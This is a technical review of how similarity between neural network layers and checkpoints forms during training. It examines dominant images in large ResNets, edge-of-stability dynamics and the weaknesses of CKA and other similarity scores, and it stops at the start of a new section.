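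Weight decay and batch normalization can also destabilize training, as Lobacheva, Kodryan and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training with Batch Normalization*. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 1,000 epochs at a constant learning rate. Once a network fitted its training data almost perfectly, the gradients became small and weight decay shrank the weights. The steps then grew relative to the weights until the network jumped to a much higher loss. The jump made the weights grow again, and the cycle repeated. A similar jump is one possible cause of ResNet-164's late departures, and spikes in its training loss near epochs 120 and 240 would support this. But Lobacheva and colleagues report that the cycle does not persist under ordinary schedules with a changing learning rate and relatively few epochs.

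The learning rate could still have affected the last part of training. Between epochs 240 and 300 it fell from 10% of its peak to almost zero, which may be why ResNet-164 did not depart from its final form again. The run may also have ended before another departure could happen. Comparing ResNet-38 (10×) with ResNet-164 can't isolate the effect of the learning rate, because the two networks have different designs and may have had different peak rates. The researchers chose among peaks of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01.

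Isolating the learning rate's effect would require a second run with a constant rate and everything else unchanged, because movement can slow even at a constant rate. Wilam found this in OpenCoder-1.5B. That model's type of optimizer moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. If the steps were independent, the total distance would grow with the square root of their number. In the one layer Wilam measured, the weights moved 65% of the distance expected from independent steps over 20,000 to 30,000 steps early in training. Late in training they moved only 30% of it, even though the learning rate was the same, because the steps cancelled each other out more.

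### Evidence from other networks

The ResNet timelines come from only four training runs, and Nguyen and colleagues judged the stability of the heatmaps by eye. All four networks are convolutional, and the study focuses on networks that are large for their small training sets. The researchers chose this setting partly because medical images are often expensive to collect, and they say larger and more varied datasets need further study.

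In 2026, two teams measured similarity between layers in a wider range of networks. Neither compared checkpoints with the finished network or looked for dominant images, so their results concern only when the pattern forms, not when the examples behind it settle.

*Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito, 2026) tracked the CKA score between each layer and the next throughout training in ResNets, VGGs and fully connected networks. Scores were often high throughout the network, which made the lowest score hard to interpret. The lowest scores were at layers 6 and 7 in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, counting each residual unit as one layer, and at layer 4 in a VGG-11 on CIFAR-100.

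They mainly wanted to find out how early they could replace a network's last layers with a small classifier. For each layer, they divided the variance within image classes by the variance between classes, then labelled the layer according to whether this ratio had risen or fallen since the first epoch. They cut the network once no label had changed for 15 epochs.

For every reported combination of network and dataset, the cut came, on average, before the first scheduled drop in the learning rate. In a ResNet-10 on CIFAR-10, for example, every run reached the cut at epoch 16, while the first drop was due at epoch 60. This is further evidence that a pattern across layers can become stable at a high learning rate. This pattern is coarser than a heatmap, though, because each label records only the direction in which a layer's ratio changed.

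In *TGO-II*, Kapil and Upla (2026) trained a 12-layer vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. They trained it for 100 epochs on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and measured its representations on the same 1,000 validation images throughout. The average similarity between layers, measured by CKA over all pairs, fell quickly early in training and then levelled off.

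A flat average is weaker evidence of a stable pattern than an unchanged heatmap, because some pairs of layers may become more alike while others become less alike. At the final epoch, neighbouring layers from 6 to 12 had consistently high similarity scores, and layers 4 and 5 had the lowest. Kapil and Upla report these scores only for that epoch, so the low score between layers 4 and 5 could have appeared at any point in the 100 epochs.

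## Why can the pattern persist while the examples change?

When one component carries nearly all the variance in every layer of a block, the heatmap depends only on how well that component matches from layer to layer, not on which images produce it. The dominant images can therefore change while the bright square stays the same, as long as they change in all the layers together.

### The same square from different images

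With one component in each layer, linear CKA reduces to the squared cosine of the angle between the two layers' centered lists of values. Suppose that at an early checkpoint, ten of 100 evaluation images produce an activation of 1 along one direction in every layer of a block, and the other 90 produce 0. The mean is 0.1, so after centering, the ten images have the value 0.9 and the rest have −0.1. Every layer in the block has this same list, so the linear CKA between any two of them is 1.

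At a later checkpoint, ten different images are dominant. The layers again share a single list, so any two of them still score 1 and the two heatmaps are identical.

Comparing a layer across the two checkpoints gives a very different result. The 20 images that are dominant at only one checkpoint each contribute 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.09 to the dot product, and the 80 that are never dominant each contribute 0.01, for a total of −1. Each list has a squared length of 9, so the cosine is −1/9 and the score, which is its square, is about 0.012. If only half the group changes, the dot product is 4 and the score is (4/9)², or about 0.20.

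More generally, let *p* be the share of images that are dominant at each checkpoint and *q* the share that are dominant at both. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\left(\frac{q-p^2}{p(1-p)}\right)^2$$

| Dominant images in common, out of 10 | Score between checkpoints | Score between layers of one checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.012 | 1 |

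The score is zero when the two groups of ten share one image, because two random groups would share one on average. Replacing a single dominant image lowers the score to 0.79. Similarity to the final model is therefore very sensitive to changes in the group, while the heatmap does not show them.

The example assumes that every layer switches to the new images at the same time. If only the first half of the block had switched, the heatmap would show two smaller squares with a score of 0.012 between them. If the layers switched gradually, the square would stay intact as long as the old and new images had the same relative strength in every layer. The heatmaps of Nguyen and colleagues hardly changed after the block had formed, so the layers probably switched roughly together. But they would not show a brief split between two checkpoints.

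### What carries one component through so many layers?

Shortcuts could explain why the pattern persists. A ResNet unit outputs *x* + *F*(*x*), so a large component of *x* survives unless *F* cancels it. Suppose an image enters a block with an activation of 100 along one direction, and each of the next 50 units adds a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction. The additions have a combined length of only about 7, so the original component still dominates. Shortcuts would also make the layers change together during training, because the later layers immediately receive any change in which images the early layers respond to.

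Nguyen and colleagues (2020) compared linear probes trained on activations just before and just after each shortcut rejoins the main path. They concluded that shortcuts are important for preserving the representations inside a block.

The units may also amplify the component. *Residual Alignment* (Li and Papyan, 2024) approximated each unit of a trained ResNet by a matrix of derivatives, which describes how a small change in the unit's input changes *F*(*x*). The input directions to which each unit was most sensitive largely coincided with the output directions in which it responded, and both sets of directions were similar from one unit to the next. This alignment was absent at initialization and developed during training.

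In such a network, a unit of strength *s* multiplies a component along a shared direction by 1 + *s*, and the next unit multiplies it again. Li and Papyan found that the strength of the *i*-th unit was close to 1/*i* once the alignment had begun. If the approximation were exact, the component would grow between the fourth and fifteenth units by a factor of

$$\frac{5}{4}\times\frac{6}{5}\times\cdots\times\frac{16}{15}=4$$

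It would grow by the same amount at every unit. Li and Papyan did find that the representations of an image are roughly evenly spaced along a line.

Li and Papyan did not compute CKA or look for dominant images, and the aligned directions seem to be related more to classes than to colours. Networks trained on more classes had more aligned directions, and in fully connected networks the number of strong directions was at most the number of classes. Li and Papyan also used a weight decay of 0.1 in their convolutional networks, at least 20 times as strong as in the experiments on blocks. They report that strong weight decay increases the alignment.

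The alignment disappeared when the shortcuts were removed, but wide networks without shortcuts still develop blocks, so something else must be able to carry a component through the layers. Rosenfeld and Risteski point to earlier work showing that training lines up the strongest directions of adjacent layers even in plain networks, which amplifies some signals and suppresses others.

Spare capacity probably matters too. In a small network, linear probes improve from layer to layer, so each layer adds information about the class, and an old component would soon lose its share of the variance. A network with more layers than the task needs has less to gain from changing the representation at every layer. This would explain why shrinking the training set makes a block appear, and why deleting units from a block does little harm. But this is an interpretation, since neither experiment shows why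 training did not change the component.

### Training images that pull in opposite directions

Rosenfeld and Risteski's work suggests why the dominant images would change. For example, a training step that makes "plane" more likely for every image with a blue sky lowers the loss on images of planes but raises it on images of birds or anything else against a blue sky. The two groups have large gradients that point in opposite directions, which Rosenfeld and Risteski call opposing signals.

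They looked for such groups by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses the whole training set. They recorded the loss on each training image, picked out the images whose loss had risen or fallen most in the latest step, and sorted them into groups by eye. One pair of groups was cars and trucks with visible wheels and headlights. A small language model had similar pairs, such as passages where "the" follows a colon and passages where a new line does.

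The losses of paired groups swung in opposite directions, and the swings grew and shrank throughout training. The images also had far larger gradients than randomly chosen ones. Rosenfeld and Risteski sorted the images by eye, which leaves room for judgement, but they also published the unsorted images for several networks and seeds.

The swings depend on the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights move in a given direction. Near the bottom of a bowl-shaped valley with curvature *λ*, a gradient step with learning rate *η* multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − *ηλ*. With a learning rate of 0.1, a curvature of 15 gives a factor of −0.5, so the weights overshoot the bottom but land half as far from it. A curvature of 20 gives −1, and the weights jump back and forth forever. A curvature of 21 gives −1.1, and the swings grow about elevenfold in 25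 steps.

Stability therefore requires the curvature to be below 2/*η* in every direction. During training, the curvature in the steepest direction, called the sharpness, often rises until it reaches this threshold and then hovers there. Researchers call this the edge of stability. Large swings push the weights towards regions where the loss is less sharply curved, which keeps them from diverging.

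Images with very large activations contribute a lot of curvature. If an image produces an activation *a* and the next layer multiplies it by a weight *w*, the output is *aw*. For a squared-error loss, the curvature with respect to *w* is proportional to *a*², so an activation 100 times the usual size contributes 10,000 times the usual curvature.

### How a discarded feature can return

Rosenfeld and Risteski analysed a linear network with two layers to show how opposing signals could produce this behaviour. Its inputs have ordinary features, which predict the target with coefficients *β*, and an outlier feature that is zero for all but a small share of inputs. The outlier feature is positive for half of the unusual inputs and negative for the other half, but it raises the target equally in both cases. No linear use of it can fit both halves, so its best weight is zero. If *b* and *b*<sub>o</sub>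 are the first-layer weights on the ordinary and outlier features, and *c* is a second-layer weight that multiplies both, the loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{2}\|cb-\beta\|^2+\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(c^2\|b_o\|^2+1\right)$$

Here *α* reflects the size of the outlier feature. The curvature with respect to *b*<sub>o</sub> is *αc*².

At first the loss on the unusual inputs is so steep that *b*<sub>o</sub> quickly shrinks, and the network nearly stops using the outlier feature. Training then increases *c* to fit the ordinary features. Because *c* multiplies both kinds of feature, this also raises the curvature *αc*². For example, with *α* = 100 and a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200, and the curvature rises from 100 when *c* is 1 to 225 when *c* is 1.5. Past the threshold, *b*<sub>o</sub> starts to swing around zero with growing amplitude, so the network uses the outlier feature again. Rosenfeld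 and Risteski proved the initial drop and the later rise in sharpness, and saw the growing swings in simulations.

Similar swings appeared in their test with a block of sky colour. Once the ResNet-18's response to the colour had grown, its prediction swung towards "plane" and away again while the response declined. At around step 3,000, the network used the feature again for a while. This resembles what happened in ResNet-164, where one image gained and lost its large activations more than once.

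The swings seem to cause the decline in the network's response to colour. When the network predicts "plane" too strongly for images with a blue sky, those that show something else get a high loss and large gradients, which push the network to rely less on the colour. Rosenfeld and Risteski tested this with a VGG-11, a plain convolutional network. At an ordinary learning rate, its response to several colours began to decline after training reached the edge of stability. At a very low rate, the network did not swing, and the responses kept growing.

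The architecture, optimizer and batch size also mattered. The decline was smaller in the VGG-11 than in the ResNet-18, which Rosenfeld and Risteski attribute to the VGG-11's lack of shortcuts. The ResNet-18's response shrank quickly with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. When they trained a VGG-11 on batches of 128 images, the batch size used in the block experiments, opposing groups still swung, but not at every step.

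### Outliers matter more when they share a direction

Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) found in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* that being unusual is not enough for an example to dominate the curvature. They trained a small fully connected network to distinguish cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They created outliers by shifting the pixel values of 50 typical images away from the average image of the other class. All the shifts were along the same line, in opposite directions for the two classes.

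Kwag and colleagues then measured how closely the outliers' combined gradient matched the most sharply curved direction in weight space. The squared cosine of the angle between them approached 1 as the network neared the edge of stability. For images near the border between the two classes, it stayed below 0.2.

A second version of the experiment moved each outlier just as far but in its own random direction. The match with the most curved direction collapsed, and the outliers' influence on the curvature fell by a factor of about ten. Gradients in random directions partly cancel, so fifty gradients of length 1 have a combined length of only about 7, compared with 50 if they are parallel.

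This may be why the dominant images of a network look alike. A blue background shifts many pixels the same way in every image that has one, whereas odd images with nothing in common would not share such a shift. The comparison is loose, because Kwag and colleagues created their outliers artificially and measured gradients instead of principal components.

The study also looked at individual neurons in a much smaller network, with 50 hidden neurons, trained on points in a plane. When eight outliers were shifted in a shared direction, two neurons came to respond to most of them and to at most 1.5% of the other points. These neurons had formed by the time the network reached the edge of stability. When the outliers were shifted in random directions, some rarely active neurons also formed for them, but the network fitted those outliers much less well. This is the part of the study closest to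 dominant images, since a group with a shared trait came to produce strong activations of its own.

The outliers dominated the curvature at first, but their influence declined once the larger network reached the edge of stability, and the most curved direction turned towards the images near the class border. To test whether reaching the edge caused this change, Kwag and colleagues copied the network at that moment and halved the copy's learning rate, which doubled the sharpness threshold from 200 to 400. In the copy, the outliers' gradient stayed closely aligned with the most curved direction until the sharpness reached the new threshold.

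Ordinary images showed the same pattern more weakly. Before training reached the edge of stability, an image's distance from its class average had almost no correlation with how well its gradient matched the most curved direction (−0.11). At the edge, the correlation rose to 0.39, and later it turned negative.

### Would dominance change or last?

These accounts allow the dominant images either to change or to persist, depending on the learning rate. At a high rate, a crude feature should grow quickly, reach the edge of stability, and then lose influence or be replaced by another. If the rate falls faster than the sharpness can rise, the group that is dominant at the time should stay dominant. That would be consistent with a block whose dominant images change early in training and settle late.

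The timing fits this explanation less well. Under the cosine schedule, the threshold 2/*η* was only about a quarter above its minimum at epoch 90, when ResNet-38 (10×) settled. At epoch 240 it was about ten times its minimum, yet ResNet-164 was still far from its final state. The sharpness could have risen along with the threshold, but Nguyen and colleagues did not measure it. Momentum and small batches also change the threshold, so this comparison is rough.

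Rosenfeld and Risteski report that the most influential opposing signals seem to become more complex as training goes on, but the images that dominate a finished ResNet-164 still share a feature as simple as a white or blue background.

A change in which images dominate the curvature is not enough to show that a network's first principal component has changed, because an image that no longer affects the curvature may still have very large activations. Image classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss, whose gradient almost vanishes once the network classifies an image confidently and correctly. Kwag and colleagues used squared error in their main experiments, but when they switched to cross-entropy, the outliers' influence on the curvature fell by orders of magnitude, and images with deliberately wrong labels became the most influential group.

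Training at the edge also stopped helping outliers as the number of classes increased. It helped with two or three classes of small ImageNet images, but not with five or with ten, the number of classes in CIFAR-10.

None of these studies directly tested the link between opposing signals and dominant datapoints. Neither Rosenfeld and Risteski nor Kwag and colleagues checked whether their outliers determined a layer's first component, and Nguyen and colleagues did not measure gradients or curvature. The opposing signals are also training images, while the dominant datapoints were test images. A shared background colour could connect the two groups, but nobody has checked whether it does.

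A direct test could take two copies of a ResNet-110 shortly after its block has formed and train them on the same batches in the same order, one at the original learning rate and the other at half that rate. If the edge of stability drives the turnover, the same images should stay dominant for longer at the lower rate. Recording the loss on training images with the same background colours would show whether the losses of opposing groups start to oscillate before the dominant images change.

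### Initial weights or the order of the images?

The dominant images also differ between seeds. Separating the effect of the initial weights from that of the batches requires varying them independently.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes such an experiment with small ResNets on CIFAR-10. Three seeds controlled the initial weights, the order of the images and the random alterations to them. In short training runs, accuracy varied less when only one seed changed than when all three did. After 64 epochs, the difference had almost disappeared. The standard deviation in test accuracy was 0.158 percentage points when only the initial weights varied and 0.160 when all three varied.

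Multiplying a single initial weight by 1.001 and then training for 128 epochs gave a network whose predictions differed from the original's on 5.14% of test images, almost as much as the 5.19% difference between two networks with different seeds. Changing only the first batch had a similar effect.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, examined when this sensitivity occurs. They copied a partly trained network, altered the copy slightly, and trained both on the same batches in the same order. Changing one weight early in training reliably sent the two networks to different solutions, meaning the loss rose along the straight line between their final weights. The same change later in training did not have this effect. Wider and shallower networks were more stable, but sensitivity near initialization never disappeared.

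Either the initial weights or the batches can produce nearly all of the final difference, and their effects are not additive, so it makes little sense to ask what share comes from each. Evidence from other settings is broadly similar. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that initial weights and data order had about equal effects on how models handled inputs unlike their training data. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that data order may matter slightly more than initial weights in determining which kinds of text contribute most to a small language model's training.

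These findings concern predictions, solutions or the influence of data, and the choice of a dominant colour could work differently. A network with random weights already responds more strongly to some colours than to others, which could give one of them an early advantage. In ResNet-110, the first component explained most of the variance after about 30 batches, so if the initial weights largely determine the first group of dominant images, changing the data order should often leave that group the same. The final group could still differ, because later batches could also affect it. Training several large ResNets from the same initial weights with different data orders, and recording their dominant images throughout, would show how long any early advantage lasts.

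## How much of the result comes from the similarity score?

In the large ResNets, the representations at many checkpoints had low similarity to those of the final model. Either the whole representation was still changing, or only its largest component was. Linear CKA gives so much weight to large components that a low score could result from either.

### When one component holds 90% of the variance

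Suppose a layer's representation has two components at an early checkpoint, one explaining 90% of the variance and the other 10%. By the end of training, a different group of images is dominant, and the first component's list of values has become orthogonal to both of the early lists. The second component still places every input exactly where it did before. Only this unchanged component adds to the numerator of linear CKA:

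$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{0.1^2}{0.9^2+0.1^2}=\frac{0.01}{0.82}\approx 0.012$$

If we subtracted the first component from both checkpoints, the score would be exactly 1, so anyone who saw only the original score would wrongly conclude that almost nothing had survived. If the unchanged 10% were spread evenly over ten components, the original score would be even lower, about 0.001.

The score is just as misleading in the opposite case, where the first component stays fixed and the second becomes orthogonal. The score is then 0.81/0.82, or about 0.988. A high similarity to the final model is therefore weak evidence about the smaller components.

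Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived a general version of this result. They replaced one component of a dataset with random noise of the same variance and compared the altered dataset with the original. If the replaced component is number *k*, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

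Normalized Bures similarity follows the same formula without the squares. Angular Procrustes similarity rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and converts the remaining angle into a score between 0 and 1. The formulas closely matched the scores for five sets of recordings from monkey brains. The table gives the three scores for the example above.

| What changes | Linear CKA | Normalized Bures | Angular Procrustes |
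|---|---|---|---|
| The 90% component | 0.012 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| The 10% component | 0.988 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The alternatives reveal a change in the small component much better, but they also give low scores when the large component changes. Using one of them therefore doesn't replace measuring the remainder separately.

A share of 90% is realistic for some networks. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that in language models with very large activations in their middle layers, one or two components explained 50% to 90% of the variance there. In models without such activations, it took hundreds.

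### The comparison that is missing

Nguyen and colleagues removed the dominant images only from heatmaps of fully trained networks. They did not report a comparison between a checkpoint and the final model with those images removed, so their low scores show that the dominant part of the representation changed, but not how much the rest changed.

The missing test would be simple to run on saved checkpoints. For example, one could remove the dominant images and recompute the similarity between the ResNet-110 at epoch 50 and the final model. If the score rose from near 0 to near 1, the ordinary images would already have had their final arrangement at epoch 50, and later training would mainly have changed which images produced the largest activations. If it stayed low, the arrangement of the ordinary images would also have changed after epoch 50.

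The comparison should exclude all images that are dominant at either checkpoint. If only the final group were removed, the early group would still determine the early checkpoint's first component, and the score could stay low even if all the other images were arranged identically at both checkpoints. Removing images with blue backgrounds also removes many planes, so a fair control would leave out an equal number of ordinary images from the same classes.

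Nguyen and colleagues found that penalizing the first component during training made networks from different seeds more alike, which is some indirect evidence that part of the remainder survives. But the penalty changed the training itself, so the result does not show what an ordinary ResNet-110 has in common with its own earlier checkpoints.

### A few inputs can lower the score almost to zero

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens to linear CKA when a group of inputs moves in one direction and all the others stay where they are. They call this a subset translation, and they cite dominant images as an example that arises naturally. They proved that as the group moves further and further away, the score between the original and altered representations approaches

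$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|m\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

Here *ρ* is the group's share of the inputs, *m* is its average activation vector before the move, and 𝔼‖*x*‖² is the average squared length of all the centered activation vectors. *D* is the effective number of components, (Σ*λ*<sub>i</sub>)²/Σ*λ*<sub>i</sub>², which is 1 if one component has all the variance and 25 if 25 components share it equally.

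The group can be a single image. With 10,000 images, *D* = 25 and one image of typical length, the limit is about 0.0001 × 1 × 5 = 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 images have not moved. A single image has to move very far to have this effect. A hundred images moving together add the same variance by moving about a tenth as far, which is one reason a group with a shared background colour can have so much influence.

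A low score doesn't mean that the network's function has changed, either. Davari and colleagues shifted the representations of some images in the last hidden layer of a small image classifier, in a direction that kept the classes equally well separated. CKA with the original representation quickly fell to zero, but a single linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. So ResNet-164 could have made nearly the same predictions despite its low similarity to its final state at epoch 240.

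The researchers also trained an image classifier to produce chosen heatmaps while keeping its outputs as close as possible to the original ones. One version had a heatmap shaped like a Christmas tree, and its accuracy went from 85.9% to 85.5%. Wide ResNet-34 networks could take on the heatmap of a narrow one with little change in accuracy. In a network trained to make all its layers similar, part of one class moved far away from the other images. Training had produced something like dominant images, although the researchers had not specified how the network should change its heatmap.

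Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, ran a similar test on 10,000 representations from a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. They moved 2% of them in random directions. As they moved these farther, linear CKA between the original and altered sets fell nearly to zero.

### Scores based on order instead of size

Soares and colleagues propose scores that limit the influence of outliers. Their triplet similarity index compares an anchor input with two others, and the score is the share of all such triplets in which the same input is closer to the anchor in both representations. For unrelated representations it is about 0.5, regardless of the number of inputs or neurons. A second version, the quadruplet index, compares the distances within two separate pairs of inputs.

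If 2% of the points move, about 0.98³, or 94%, of the triplets contain only points that stayed in place, so the triplet index can't fall below this value however far the moved points go. In the test with 2% outliers, both indices stayed high.

The same reasoning could help answer the question about the ResNets. If 1% of the images were dominant at either checkpoint and all the others kept their arrangement, the triplet index would be at least 0.97. If 10% were dominant, it would be at least 0.73. An index of 0.6 would therefore mean that the arrangement of the ordinary images had also changed.

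Soares and colleagues did track their indices during training, though in a vision transformer and without looking for dominant images. They compared its representation at each epoch with the final one, averaging over five runs on CIFAR-10. Both indices rose steadily from about 0.5 to 1. A small group of outliers cannot explain values near 0.5, so training changed the representations of most inputs, as expected when a network starts from random weights. Similarity to the finished network from another seed also rose but did not reach 1. It remains unclear what changed in the ResNets after the heatmap had stabilized.

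Ordinal scores can also miss changes in magnitude. If the activations of the dominant images became ten times larger, those images would still be the furthest from the ordinary ones. The order of distances, and therefore the triplet index, would hardly change, even though this growth is what creates a block.

Counting shared nearest neighbours is another option, but outliers can distort it. In the test with 2% outliers, neighbour overlap also fell nearly to zero. Soares and colleagues traced this to finding neighbours with dot products, which can make a single point with very large activations count as the nearest neighbour of many others.

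### How other kernels treat dominant images

A kernel is a rule that assigns a similarity to each pair of inputs. Linear CKA uses the dot product of their activation vectors. The cosine kernel divides that dot product by the lengths of both vectors. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is exp(−*d*²/2*σ*²), where *d* is the distance between the vectors and *σ* sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The table shows invented examples, before centering and with *σ* = 1.

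| Pair of images | Linear | Cosine | RBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dominant images in the same direction, lengths 100 and 60 | 6,000 | 1 | about 0 |
| A dominant and an ordinary image at right angles, lengths 100 and 1 | 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| Two ordinary images in similar directions, length 1 each | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

With the linear kernel, the pair of dominant images outweighs everything else. With the cosine kernel, length doesn't matter, but the dominant images still form a separate group. With the RBF kernel, dominant images are dissimilar even to one another, because they lie far apart despite pointing in the same direction.

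Nguyen and colleagues tried all three kernels, with several values of *σ*. The choice of kernel made little difference to the heatmaps of a small network but changed those of large networks considerably, with the linear kernel producing the clearest blocks. When they removed the dominant images, the blocks and most of these differences disappeared. If kernels disagree strongly, then, a few inputs may be dominating the measurement.

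No kernel removes the problem. With the cosine kernel, if all the ordinary images point in nearly the same direction, the contrast between them and the dominant group can still be the largest source of variation after centering. With the RBF kernel, the score depends heavily on *σ*. Davari and colleagues drew 20,000 points from two separate cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube without changing the distances within either cube. Both linear CKA and RBF CKA with *σ* at the median distance quickly fell below 0.2. With *σ* at a fifth of the median, the move did not affect the score, but a kernel that narrow captures only very local relationships, some of which may be trivial.

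Narrow kernels also need more data to give stable scores. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), RBF scores with *σ* = 0.2 still varied slightly more between samples of 30,000 images than linear scores did between samples of 10,000.

### Scores can also be too high

How far the plain CKA formula overstates similarity depends on the numbers of inputs and neurons. Murphy and colleagues give an approximation for the score between two matrices of independent random numbers. If both have *N* rows and *P* columns, it simplifies to

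$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{P}{P+N+1}$$

For 10,000 inputs and 64 neurons, the formula gives 0.006 for pure noise, which is negligible. But an early convolutional layer can produce 16,000 activations per image, and with a batch of 256 images the formula gives 0.98. Real activations are correlated, so the bias is usually smaller than for independent columns.

Nguyen and colleagues used the debiased estimator for their checkpoint comparisons, and an upward bias could not have produced their low scores. But debiasing does not reduce the influence of dominant images, because the large variance of these images is a real property of the activations.

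Murphy and colleagues also recommend shuffling the inputs of one representation, so that its rows no longer match those of the other, and recomputing the score. When they compared image networks with recordings of magnetic fields from human brains, the plain score was the same whether or not the recordings matched the images. The debiased score was about zero for shuffled data.

A similarity score well above chance may not reflect anything the networks have learned. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared the activations of 14 language models at the last input token on 800 reasoning problems. Untrained models with random weights averaged a CKA of 0.864 with one another, while trained models averaged 0.612. Usama and Chang attribute the untrained models' high score to their shared architecture and conclude that training makes the models less alike.

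Bias in the similarity score may account for part of this result. The formula in the paper doesn't correct for bias, and language models of this size have thousands of activations per token, against only 800 problems. With 3,000 activations per problem, even random numbers would score about 0.79. But the paper also reports how many of each problem's five nearest neighbours two models shared, which was 59% for untrained models and 44% for trained ones. Chance alone would give less than 1%, so the untrained models did arrange the problems in similar ways.

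Image networks can show the same effect. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 with an untrained one and with one trained on random labels. CKA between the networks' early layers was high, although the filters in these layers looked completely different and were not equally useful for classification.

An early checkpoint may be similar to the final model simply because both have the same architecture and receive the same inputs. If the untrained network already scores 0.8, we would learn very little about training from a score of 0.85 at epoch 10. This was not a problem in ResNet-164, where the untrained network was highly dissimilar to the trained one.

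A few coordinates with extremely large activations can also inflate the score. In *LastOPD*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3 language models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. The models' middle layers had an average CKA of 0.98, but the smaller model solved 24% of a set of mathematics problems and the larger one 83%. A few such coordinates dominated the score. When the researchers masked them, the similarities between the models' layers changed, and each layer of the smaller model tended to match best with a layer closer to the same relative depth in the larger one.

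Some researchers now routinely exclude such coordinates. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which measures how altered inputs affect language models, removes the five coordinates with the highest variance before computing CKA. This works when single neurons carry the excess variance. If a dominant direction is spread over many neurons, researchers would have to subtract the component along it instead.

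### What speaks for CKA

CKA's sensitivity to dominant images led researchers to discover a real property of large networks. Nguyen and colleagues confirmed this property without CKA by measuring the lengths of activation vectors and feeding the networks solid-colour images. A score designed to limit the influence of outliers might have made the blocks too faint to attract attention.

Giving large components more weight can also help identify corresponding layers. Kornblith and colleagues found that two networks trained from different seeds shared mainly their largest components, so the weighting helps in networks like theirs. In large ResNets with a block, however, the largest component differs most between seeds, so the same weighting obscures what the networks share.

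Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to cast doubt on linear CKA in general, and that many applications may never encounter the transformations they studied. They are most concerned about comparing models whose training procedure is unknown or uncontrolled, such as those downloaded from the internet. Checkpoints from a single run are safer to compare in this respect because they share the same architecture and training data. But the dominant images in large ResNets changed during single runs, so the concern about outliers still applies.

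A large component isn't necessarily important to the network, because the next layer can cancel it if that layer's weights are orthogonal to the component's direction. Large ResNets trained with the penalty classified images at least as well as those with a dominant component. But a component that distorts a similarity score can still be useful. Yang and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3 model to reproduce the larger one's internal activations, which eventually ruined its performance in mathematics. They thought leaving the extreme coordinates out of the training objective might help, but the model's final score was then 5.6% instead of 11.3%.

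### Controls for comparing checkpoints

A sound comparison would use the same evaluation inputs at every checkpoint, apply the debiased estimator, and report how much variance the first component explains at each checkpoint. If the first component explains a large share, similarity to the final model mostly measures how well the first components match.

| Comparison with the final network | What it would show |
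|---|---|
| The checkpoint, without images dominant at either time | Whether the ordinary images have reached their final arrangement |
| The checkpoint, without an equal number of ordinary images from the same classes | Whether using fewer images affects the score by itself |
| The checkpoint, with shuffled inputs | The score expected by chance |
| The untrained network | How much similarity comes from the architecture and inputs |
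| A finished network from another seed | How much two fully trained networks have in common |
| The final network itself, with the images in different batches | The highest score to expect if batch normalization is in training mode |

After removing images, one should check that no new group dominates the similarity score. Subtracting the first component from both representations is another way to measure the remaining similarity, and it keeps every image.

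Davari and colleagues recommend using several similarity measures and saying what each one captures. An ordinal score, which a small group of images barely affects, would be a natural addition to linear CKA for comparing checkpoints. The two scores will probably differ in absolute value. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) compared English sentences with their Italian translations in the language model DeepSeek-V3. CKA and neighbour overlap peaked at the same depth, but CKA was usually much higher. When the researchers combined the activations of the last 20 tokens, CKA was also very high in the first layers, where neighbour overlap was not.

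Neighbour overlap also depends on what fraction of the inputs count as neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs cover a wider region than ten among 100,000. With the larger set, two representations must agree on much finer distinctions to get the same score, so the number of neighbours should grow with the number of inputs.

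Researchers should decide in advance which layers to compare. Shi and colleagues examined studies that took the highest score over all pairs of layers in two models and then corrected it for chance. The highest of many scores is inflated even for shuffled inputs, by an amount that depends on the effective number of components. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction turned a positive trend with model size (0.68) into a strongly negative one (−0.85). When the layers were fixed, at middle depth or at the end, the correction did not change the trend's sign. The effective number of components also changes during training, so picking the best-matching layer at each checkpoint could create a false trend.

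## Which layers reach their final form first?

In several kinds of network, the layers near the input reach their final form before those near the output. Researchers first saw this order in small image networks and later in language models. A 2026 study of individual features in a vision transformer found the later layers more stable, but it measured something different.

### The first measurements

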